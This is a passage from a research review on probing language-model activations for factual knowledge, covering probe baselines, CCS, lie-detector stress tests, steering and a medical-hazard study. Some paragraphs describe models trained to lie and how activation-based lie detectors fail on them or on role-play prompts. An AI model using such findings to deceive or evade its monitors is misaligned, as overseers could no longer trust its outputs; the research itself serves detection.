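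The probability a model assigns to a text depends on more than what the model believes. A long or unusual phrase gets a low probability even if it is true, and when there are several correct wordings, the probability is split among them. A lettered prompt would avoid this by listing the options as A, B, C and D and comparing the probabilities of the four letters. The model could then compare the options with each other, and it would only have to produce a letter, however each option was worded.

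A better way of questioning the model might therefore close some of the gap. In *Inside-Out*, P(True) did so every time. For the Volvo question, for example, it ordered five of the eight pairs correctly, compared with three for the probability of the text.

The direction of Armstrong and colleagues had its largest advantage on TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite popular misconceptions. The probability of the text was 28.7% to 39.5% accurate, while a direction computed from TruthfulQA examples was 72.1% to 81.2% accurate. One would expect probability to be a poor guide to truth on these questions, since common falsehoods appear often in text. However, the direction could be picking up style. If the true answers in a benchmark tend to be more cautious than the false ones, 50 examples may be enough for the direction to reflect that tone. It would be a warning sign if the direction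 also worked with the questions removed, because it could not then depend on what was asked.

Gekhman and colleagues did not test prompts with lettered answer options, so their data can't show whether the gap for spouses and authors would remain with such prompts. The model itself generated the wrong answers they used, so these were answers it was prone to give, and it could still have trouble choosing the correct one with all the options listed.

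A lettered baseline would have a somewhat unfair advantage over the probe in *Inside-Out*, though, because the model would see all the options at once, while the probe reads activations computed from one candidate alone. The formal definition also excludes lettered scores, because it requires a score that depends only on the question and one answer. A fairer comparison would use a probe on the activations from the lettered prompt.

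### What activations add to everything else

Researchers can train a predictor on all the output information they have, instead of looking for the best single baseline, and then measure how much adding activations improves it. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did this to predict whether answers from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model were wrong. Their baseline used the answer and its wording, the prompt, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They trained the predictor in the same way with and without the activations.

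| Model and task | Output only (AUROC) | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open-ended | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama, open-ended | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

On the open-ended task, an activation probe that scored very well on its own added almost nothing to the output information. A better way of reading Qwen's activations raised the probe's own score to 0.978, but the gain from adding it to the output information rose only to about 0.004, the same as Llama's. On multiple-choice questions the gain was larger, and the activations alone scored higher than all the output information combined. Part of Llama's gain of 0.060, however, came from an incomplete baseline. When the researchers gave the baseline Llama's full written explanation as well as its chosen option, the gain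 fell to 0.039, with an interval of 0.026 to 0.052 that still excludes zero.

The open-ended task is a poor test of hidden factual knowledge. The model had to name the standard identifier for a computer security weakness or attack technique. Li and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if it contained an identifier missing from the official catalogue, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness was not counted as an error. A predictor given only the identifiers scored 0.983 for Qwen, so using the activations could improve on it very little.

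Other comparisons from 2026 also find modest gains:

- *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested whether code-writing models had solved a problem. For one model, a probe scored 0.842 and the better confidence measure 0.838. For another, confidence won by 0.703 to 0.677.
- *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports 0.81 for a probe on reasoning traces, against 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier using simple features of the text, such as the number and length of sentences.
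- *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) looked at models' sensitivity to shortcuts in physics questions. Adding activations to a combined baseline raised the score from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval around the gain just includes zero.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much of a probe's signal reflects the model's confidence. Carmichael trained linear probes to predict the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation between probe and loss was 0.514. Controlling for the top token's probability and the length of the activation vector reduced it to 0.289, a drop of 44%. Across 14 models, the drop averaged 60.3% and ranged from 43.8% to 75.8%.

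This percentage does not transfer directly to facts. Loss is calculated from the model's probabilities, and when the most likely token is correct, loss is the negative logarithm of the model's confidence, so a large overlap between loss and confidence is unsurprising. Whether "BMW" is a true answer does not depend on confidence in this way, so confidence might explain a larger or smaller share of a truth probe's success.

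Some of the remaining signal was useful. Carmichael took a probe trained on Wikipedia text and applied it to question answering without further training. When set to flag 20% of answers, the probe caught about one in eight of the confident errors that monitoring the output had missed. But the remaining signal was present only in a Llama model with one billion parameters, not in those with three and eight billion.

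### Hard questions and hidden facts

A probe that predicts errors may only have learned which questions are hard. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compared probes with classifiers given only the question. For Qwen3-1.7B, on a set of 784 questions, the activations improved predictions of a correct answer by three percentage points or less, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, on two other sets of factual questions, they added 21 to 25 points. The Llama result shows that the activations carried much more information about correctness than the wording of the question did, but it does not show that they carried more than the output, because the baseline contained no token probabilities.

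Comparing answers to the same question, as K does, removes the effect of question difficulty. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) compared answers both within the same question and across questions, using a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for every token. He read the model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning about logic puzzles, before it stated an answer. Across questions, a probe on these activations predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence.

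With a second set of puzzles, Kirin added simple facts about each question to the baseline, such as the number of steps in the proof. The baseline and the probe now both scored about 0.68, and combining them gave 0.734, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When he compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same puzzle, the probe ranked the correct one higher in 74% of pairs, and the baseline did so in 52%. Differences in puzzle difficulty could not explain the probe's result, but the visible text could, since a simple word-based classifier given the same 48 tokens got 75%.

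Another way to separate a model's own information from the difficulty of a question is to compare its activations with a different model's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or a different model's. On the full test sets, the other model's activations usually worked about as well. The models both succeeded or both failed on roughly 80% of factual questions, so a probe could predict one model's errors from signs that the other would fail.

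Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of factual questions, but still had none in mathematics. This suggests that models have some private information about whether they can retrieve a particular fact, but that standard tests mostly measure something else.

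### Facts that come out under other conditions

The models in the *Inside-Out* experiment were told to return only the answer. Models can often retrieve more when they are allowed to write something before answering. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, taking up to 100 answers per question. For every model and both sets of questions, reasoning raised the chance that at least one answer was correct, in some cases nearly doubling it.

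Most of the questions needed no step-by-step reasoning, so the researchers looked for other explanations of why reasoning helped. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. This raised the accuracy of a single answer from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other, which asks about the same four relations as *Inside-Out*. The extra tokens apparently let the model do more computation. Related facts also help. With its reasoning turned off, the model regained most of the benefit when it was given short lists of facts taken from the reasoning, excluding statements that gave away the answer.

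In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues studied the same problem without using activations, so they could include closed models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the text that led up to it. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered all four of their questions about it correctly, including two that reversed the relation. For example, a model might correctly say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

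GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, which newer models have since replaced, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning, and still missed 11% to 12% with it. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after success on either of two easy tests and as known only after success on all four harder ones. But recall also varied with the popularity of the page a fact came from. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from rarely visited pages, nearly as many as from popular ones, but recalled only 63.3% of those it had encoded, compared with 84.6% for popular pages. Reversed questions were also no longer harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list.

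Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems available only inside the model may just need the right prompt. Their multiple-choice result is consistent with this, since the models could recognise answers that they often failed to produce. *Inside-Out* proposes a compatible cause, which is that training after the initial stage may concentrate probability on one answer and make correct alternatives very unlikely, even though the model can still recognise them.

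### Which disagreements are real

The 40% gap in *Inside-Out* and the gain of 0.004 from Li and colleagues are compatible because they measure different things. *Inside-Out* reports a relative increase in correctly ordered pairs within each question, over the best of three untrained scores. Li and colleagues report an absolute increase in AUROC across all answers, over a trained combination of sources that had almost no room left to improve. A rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, is a relative increase of 40% but an absolute increase of 0.20.

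Kazei found a great deal of information in the activations of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, while Carmichael found almost none in one of the same size. Kazei measured how much the activations add to the question, and Carmichael measured how much they add to the model's confidence. An activation that carried only the model's confidence would do well on Kazei's test and fail Carmichael's.

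Models also differ in ways that a change of baseline cannot explain. *Inside-Out* used identical methods on Gemma and Llama and found a gap four times as large in Gemma. Carmichael found large differences between models of similar size, and even among models trained with the same recipe. An average over a handful of models, whether 40% or 60.3%, is therefore a poor guide to other models.

Researchers disagree about whether any knowledge stays hidden when a model is given the best conditions for expressing it. *Inside-Out* treats answers that never appear in 1,000 samples as evidence of a fundamental limit in how models generate text. Calderon and colleagues expect the right context to bring out many such facts, and *Thinking to Recall*, which shares its first author with *Inside-Out*, shows that reasoning does so in other models. To test these views, researchers could take the 9% of questions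 where the probe found an answer that sampling had missed, run them again with reasoning, lettered prompts and a trained classifier on the output, and count how many answers only the probe can still pick out.

Only the developers of the leading closed models could run the internal half of that experiment on them. If a gap remained, it would show that activations help rank correct answers above wrong ones, but not whether the probe was detecting truth or something that usually accompanies it.

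## What a successful probe shows, and what it leaves open

Suppose the regulator trains a probe on statements about other people's criminal records, and the probe ranks the true statement about the applicant above the false one. She does not yet know whether it is detecting truth or something else, such as how ordinary a statement sounds. She also does not know whether the model uses this information when it writes an answer, because the probe is a separate program and may detect something in the activations that the rest of the model does not use.

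To find out what a probe detects, researchers test it on texts where truth is separated from the features that usually accompany it. To find out whether the model uses that information, they change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Finding truth without labels

Most probes learn from statements that people have already labeled true or false. This doesn't work for questions whose answers nobody can check, so Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to train a probe without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), is now mainly of historical interest, but some of the objections to it also apply to other probes.

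CCS starts with yes-no questions and adds each answer in turn, as in "Is Paris the capital of France? Yes" and "Is Paris the capital of France? No". The probe reads the activations for both texts and gives each a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Nobody tells it which answer is right. Over $n$ questions, training minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\left[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\, p_i^-\}^2\right)$$

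The first term, for consistency, is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, for confidence, is small when one of them is close to 0. Without it, the probe could give 0.5 to everything. For one question, the terms work out as follows:

| $p^+$ ("Yes") | $p^-$ ("No") | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
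| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe could also get a low loss just by detecting whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own most likely answers, adjusted so that half were "Yes", were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. On GPT-J, the only model tested with a design like those behind today's chatbots, CCS was right 61.7% of the time.

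Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the prompt to encourage more wrong answers. This didn't affect most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate on the same model, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was the most promising result, because the probe kept working when the model's output became less reliable.

### Why consistency does not single out truth

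The last two rows of the table have the same loss, although one marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true and the other marks it as false. Burns and colleagues therefore tried both interpretations of a probe's output and reported the more accurate one. But a probe can also be right about some questions and wrong about others without increasing its loss.

Google DeepMind researchers proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023). For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, a probe can output 1 and 0 for questions that have the property and 0 and 1 for the rest. Every question then falls into one of the last two rows of the table, so the total loss is zero. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, covers probes that are less than certain. If both probabilities are replaced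 with one minus their value wherever the probe gives an unwanted answer, the answer flips and the loss stays the same.

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, using positive and negative film reviews. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead distinguished the two words perfectly.

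In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's. The prompt also called Alice an expert whose answers everyone copies, so a model that accepted this description would have had a reason to agree with her. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may instead have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

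Another test avoids this second problem because Alice never states an opinion on the text in question. In the examples given to the model, she sorts texts by topic and always mislabels the ones about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for texts about companies while getting other topics right. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Two simpler methods that also use no labels were much less affected.

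*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reports a similar failure of CCS on simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", using a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. The probes reached a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, their average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for those with one. They had mostly learned to detect the word "not", even though CCS subtracts each group's average activation to prevent this.

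A better way of removing the "not" might fix that failure. Levinstein and Herrmann's broader objection is that properties other than truth also obey the laws of probability. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is also 1. The same holds if any other property replaces "commonly believed". Adding more laws of probability to the loss would rule out some properties, but many would remain.

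Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have this problem too. A model can better predict internet text if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth. In a talk, Varma (2024) suggested looking for differences between how a model represents truth and how it represents other things, instead of relying on consistency alone.

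### What labelled probes learn

Labels solve part of this problem, since a probe that detects "Banana" will do badly on correctly labeled reviews. But the labels only cover statements that people can label with confidence. Among these, the true statements are nearly the same ones that are easy to verify online, appear in textbooks and are socially acceptable to say. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven such properties, and a probe could get an excellent score by detecting any of them instead of truth.

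They also trained probes on labelled statements from six other topics. At the last layer, these probes were 82.6% accurate on scientific facts but only 40.8% accurate on negated versions. This is worse than guessing, so the probes often gave a fact and its negation the same verdict. Even with the original facts and some negated statements about companies in the training data, accuracy on the negated facts was only 52.6%, or 60.1% at the best of the three layers tested.

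Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what else probes might be detecting. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the eight existing probes they tested separated true from false answers well, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a role, and every true one followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could separate them perfectly just by detecting which instruction the model had received.

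When researchers put both answers after the same role-playing instruction, one probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and another's fell from 0.901 to 0.328. To separate truth from obedience, they also told the model to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The probes then compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. All but one of the older probes scored below 0.5, and the exception scored exactly 0 in a different test. In the older probes' training data, true answers had usually also followed instructions.

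Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on basic facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. They included examples where the instructions required a wrong answer, so the true answer was unlikely and went against the instructions. The new probe scored 0.976 on the role-playing test with matching instructions and 1.000 on the obedience test and two similar ones. The role-playing result is better evidence, because the training data contained no flat-earthers but was designed with the other three tests in mind. The researchers expect to find more of these unwanted correlations. On Gemma 4, one older probe passed those three tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on role-playing.

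Probes may also fail when a model has learned to lie instead of being told to. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) trained 13 models to lie and checked their written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every detector that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only instructed to lie.

### Different skills and different wording

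A probe that is accurate at one task can be useless at another. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using ten sets of questions covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and other tasks. The signal was strongest at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For one Mistral model on trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token to these words raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

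The probes also worked on tasks that required similar skills, such as recalling other facts, but did no better than token probabilities on tasks that required different skills. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several distinct ways of encoding truth instead of a universal one. The experiment is also consistent with a shared truth signal that the probes missed because a stronger, task-specific one was easier to learn. Von Klinski's results make this explanation more plausible, since changing the training data alone produced a probe that worked in many more settings.

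Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, examined whether probes fail because the probe is bad or because the model's representation is weak. They altered true and false statements by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, rearranging the words in the style of the film character Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested a new probe on each kind of altered text. If a new probe still couldn't separate true statements from false ones, the problem presumably lay in the activations.

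Haller and colleagues tested ten models and trained more than 2,000 probes. On simple statements, the probes for a Llama model with eight billion parameters started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Scores fell as the statements became less like ordinary text, measured by the probability the model assigned to the words. They fell for every model family, though to very different degrees, and just as fast for questions that the model could answer correctly.

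Negation was an exception, because a probe trained on negated statements separated true from false as well as with the original statements. This partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann, whose probes had failed to learn how negation works. The activations could still contain the information needed to handle it.

Haller and colleagues interpret the decline as evidence that models learn shallow knowledge tied to familiar wording. The model may instead have had difficulty processing the altered sentences, just as a person who knows the capital of France may hesitate over a badly misspelt sentence about it. In one comparison, the model's own true-or-false judgements declined even faster than the probes, which fits this explanation. The translations are harder to explain this way, because they lowered the probe's score considerably even though the model assigned them no lower a probability than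 the originals. However, machine translation can also introduce errors.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an even sharper drop. A direction for honesty scored at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased ones. However, replacing individual words lowered the score about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. If wording were the whole cause, the smaller changes would probably have lowered it less, so something else may have contributed, such as the use of a separate set of questions for the paraphrases.

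Many of these studies use short statements written for testing, like "Rome is the name of a country". In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built more realistic sets, including statements based on what each model tends to generate. With two open models, they confirmed part of the earlier findings but found that probes still had difficulty with the generated text. However, Han, Band and colleagues report in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* that activations predict factual accuracy well in long answers that models generate, about as well as methods that compare many sampled answers.

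### Changing activations to see what happens

Even a probe that tracked truth everywhere would leave open whether the model uses what the probe finds. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he believes the opposite and loses money by trading on it. Similarly, a probe can turn information in the activations into correct answers that play no part in what the model writes.

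One way to test for use is activation patching. A researcher runs the prompt "The capital of France is" and saves the activation at the token "France" in some layer. She then runs "The capital of Italy is", replaces the activation at "Italy" with the saved one, and lets the model finish. The effect of the patch is

$$\log P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{patched run}) - \log P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{original run})$$

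If the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the effect is ln 500, or about 6.2. This shows that the model's answer depends on something in the patched activation. But the patch copies everything in the activation, so it may have supplied only the information that the question is about France. The link from France to Paris could be stored in a later layer.

Steering is more selective. The researcher adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activation $h$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

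$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In the three-dimensional example from the start, adding twice the direction for "concerns France" moves the slider from 3 to 5. Researchers often compute the direction $v$ by subtracting the average activation for one group of texts from the average for another. They should also test random directions of the same length, because any large enough change to the activations can alter an answer.

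A change in the output shows that the direction can influence the model, but not that it normally does, because a strong intervention may create activations that no real text produces. If the output doesn't change, the model may still use the information, since it could have copies in other layers or tokens that the researcher didn't alter.

The choice of direction can also make a causal test almost circular. In *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) look for features that are more active when the correct answer follows the question than when a wrong one does. They push the activation slightly forwards and backwards along each feature's direction and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer. If the push raises that probability enough, they conclude that the model has latent knowledge of the fact. But if the correct answer is "Paris", a feature that simply represents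 that word would pass, because strengthening it would probably make "Paris" more likely in any sentence. Someone who mistakenly entered "Lyon" as the correct answer could find a feature for "Lyon" in the same way, and would wrongly conclude that the model knows the answer is "Lyon".

Locating a fact in a model has also proved a poor guide to changing it. In 2023, Hase and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find the layers that mattered most for recalling particular facts in GPT-J, but the results did not predict which layers were best to edit to change those facts. This weakened one of the main practical reasons for locating facts, although it did not show that patching had identified the wrong layers for recall.

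### Missed medical emergencies

The most detailed test of whether researchers can correct a model by using its internal information is *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which used 400 short patient cases. Of these, 144 contained a hazard, such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. A physician wrote 200 cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians decided which cases were hazardous.

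Basu and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 7B to say whether each case contained a hazard and what to do about it. A program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a listed phrase such as "call 911" or "same day". By this measure, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%, and correctly passed 216 of the 256 harmless cases. A linear probe on its activations, trained on the physicians' labels, separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, or 98.2%. The researchers describe the difference between 98.2% and 45% as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

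This subtraction compares two different quantities. An AUROC measures ranking and has no cut-off, while the 45% depends on how alarming a case must be before the model uses one of the listed phrases. As in the Volvo example, a perfect ranking can still come with a cut-off that flags nothing. It is fairer to compare how many of the 400 cases each got right. The probe got about 385 right (96%) and the model got 281 (70%).

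The list of phrases also missed some good replies. Qwen often gave advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the list. With a broader list, Qwen detected 73% of hazards, or 105 of 144. Twenty-one of the hazards concerned privacy, where a sensible reply may not mention a doctor or an emergency. The probe made about 15 errors, so it detected at least about 129 hazards even if every error was a miss. A gap remains after these corrections, but it is much smaller than 53 points.

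The researchers then tried to make the models act on this information. One method used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts that users can adjust. It detected 51 of the 144 hazards. The table shows the best reported result for each method.

| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting named concepts | Steerling | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
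| Raising sparse autoencoder features | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching at layer 22 | Qwen | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Steering at layer 23 | Qwen | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Changing concepts at random corrected 26 misses and lost 29 detections, and the concept method did no better. The method worked best when it gave the hazard concepts high values taken from detected hazards, but switching those concepts off corrected almost as many misses (17). Basu and colleagues think most of Steerling's information bypasses the named concepts, since 99.92% of the concept values were below 0.01.

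In the sparse autoencoder (SAE), they found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but raising the 20 strongest changed no outcomes. They suggest that later layers compensated. However, raising random features also changed nothing, and an intervention that was too weak or faulty would give the same result. They also trained the SAE on only about 63,000 tokens from these 400 cases, so its features may have been poor.

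What they call patching was another form of steering. In both cases, they subtracted the average activation of missed hazards from that of detected hazards and added the resulting direction to the activation at the last token, so it is unsurprising that the results in neighbouring layers were similar. At a low strength, steering corrected five misses and lost five detections, while a random direction corrected seven and lost seven. At half the strength of the best result, the random direction did more harm than good and the chosen one still helped, so the chosen direction seems to matter. The researchers ran out of computing time before making this comparison at full strength.

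Even the best result may be too favourable, because Basu and colleagues computed the direction from the same hazards they tested it on. They also report the effect of steering on the 144 hazards but not on the 256 harmless cases, so the steered model may have flagged more cases of both kinds. A hospital would need to know how often the method raises false alarms before using it.

### Whether the knowledge is the model's or the physicians'

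Basu and colleagues write that the model "knows that it knows" about hazards it fails to report. But the probe learned what physicians consider hazardous from 320 labelled cases at a time. Nobody gave Qwen this information, so some of the probe's success may come from the labels. Farquhar and colleagues argue more generally that researchers have no well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what they know themselves.

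The probe seems to have needed little medical knowledge from the model. It already had an AUROC of 0.964 at the earliest layer, before most of the model's computation, and the remaining 27 layers raised that by less than 0.02. Because the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens in a case, the probe at the earliest layer had access to little more than which words the case contained.

The two halves of the data also came from different sources. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that simply labelled every physician's case a hazard and every real message harmless would get 320 of the 400 cases right, more than Qwen did, with an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe must have used more than the source to reach 0.98, but testing it on the physicians' 200 cases alone would show how much of its success depended on the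 source.

Qwen may well represent an allergic reaction as an emergency, and 65 correct detections suggest that it often does. But the same probe score could come from medical understanding, alarming vocabulary or a difference in writing style. An obvious check would be to train an equally simple classifier on the words alone. If it also reached 0.98, the activations would have added nothing beyond what the text and the physicians' labels could supply.

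Labels contribute less to a probe's success when the test answers cannot be worked out from the training items, as in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. You cannot work out whom a new person married from labeled answers about other people's marriages, so if the probe ranks the right spouse first, the information about that marriage probably came from the model. Labels contribute more in patient cases, because an allergic reaction in the training data helps the probe detect the next one.

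Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate monitor that refers suspicious cases to a person. The probe could do this job well even if it only detected vocabulary, so the source of the knowledge may not matter to a hospital. But it matters a great deal to anyone who claims that the model knew about an emergency and failed to report it.

### Evidence that would justify the claim

To claim that a model represents a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, researchers would need a signal that tracks the fact through rewording, negation, translation, and instructions to answer falsely or play a role. The probe should be trained on other facts and should outperform a classifier that sees only the text. It would also help to train a copy of the model to state sincerely that the capital is Lyon. A probe that reads the model's own representation should then favour Lyon, while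 one that has learned what people consider true might still favour Paris.

To show that the model uses a fact that a probe has found, researchers would need to change the signal and see the model's answers change in the right way. If they replace Paris with Lyon in the representation of France's capital, the model should give different answers to questions that depend on the capital, such as where the French parliament probably meets. The model's answers about Italy should stay the same, and random changes of equal size should not have this effect. Weakening the signal in ordinary prompts should make the correct answer less likely, which would show that the model normally relies on it.

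The work described here meets only parts of this standard. The probe by von Klinski and colleagues comes closest to meeting the part on representation, but they tested how the probe ranks answers, not whether the model uses the same direction. Basu and colleagues changed the model's behaviour, but did not first establish what their probe had detected.

A claim about the job applicant would be harder to support than one about Paris. A probe trained on other people's records might favour "no conviction" because most of them had none. The regulator would have to compare him with people who have similar descriptions but different records, and check that the signal follows the records. She would then have to show that strengthening the signal for his clean record, by an amount that occurs in ordinary use, would have changed the answer to the prompt that produced the false statement. If the training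 data contained nothing about him, the model would probably have no representation of his clean record, and it would have made up the false statement rather than failed to report what it knew.

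## Translating activations into words

A probe detects only the property someone trained it to detect. If the regulator trained hers to detect a clean record, it would not show that the model had confused the applicant with someone with the same name, or had taken the prompt for fiction. Other methods turn an activation into readable text, so a researcher can discover things she had not thought to look for. But the text can be convincing even when it is wrong.

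The simplest of these methods, the logit lens, works reasonably well in late layers but often fails in early ones, which may not use the same coordinates as the last layer.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic correct for the change of coordinates by measuring how each layer affects the output. A small change to one number in a middle-layer activation slightly changes many numbers in the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of a middle-layer number and a last-layer number. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, the table has about 16.8 million entries.

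The effects differ from prompt to prompt, so the researchers average them:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \qquad (s \geq t)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{L,s}$ is the activation at the last layer, $L$, and token $s$, which is either the same token or a later one. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. To read a new activation $h_\ell$, the researcher multiplies it by this table and then does what the model does after its last layer:

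$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\right)$$

The function "norm" rescales the vector, and $W_U$ is the model's final matrix. Without $J_\ell$, this is the logit lens.

The averaging separates what a model is disposed to say from what it is about to say. Suppose a researcher nudges an activation towards "France" in three prompts, and the scores of three words further on rise by these made-up amounts:

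| The prompt asks for | "France" | "Paris" | "French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| The language | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| The continent | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The nudge affects "Paris" most in the first prompt, because that prompt asks for the capital, but on average it affects "France" most. Averaging over a thousand varied prompts further reduces the effects specific to any one prompt, leaving the word the model tends to produce when it mentions the concept.

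The lens can therefore list words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it lists "spider" in the middle layers, although Claude only answers "8". For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rise to the top of the list at successively later layers.

### Testing whether the model uses these words

The lens gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, and usually only a few of these are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions, typically 25 at most. Real activations lie mostly outside the J-space, and the part inside never accounts for more than 10% of the variation.

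To test whether this small part matters, the researchers measured how strongly "spider" and "ant" were present in the activations, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

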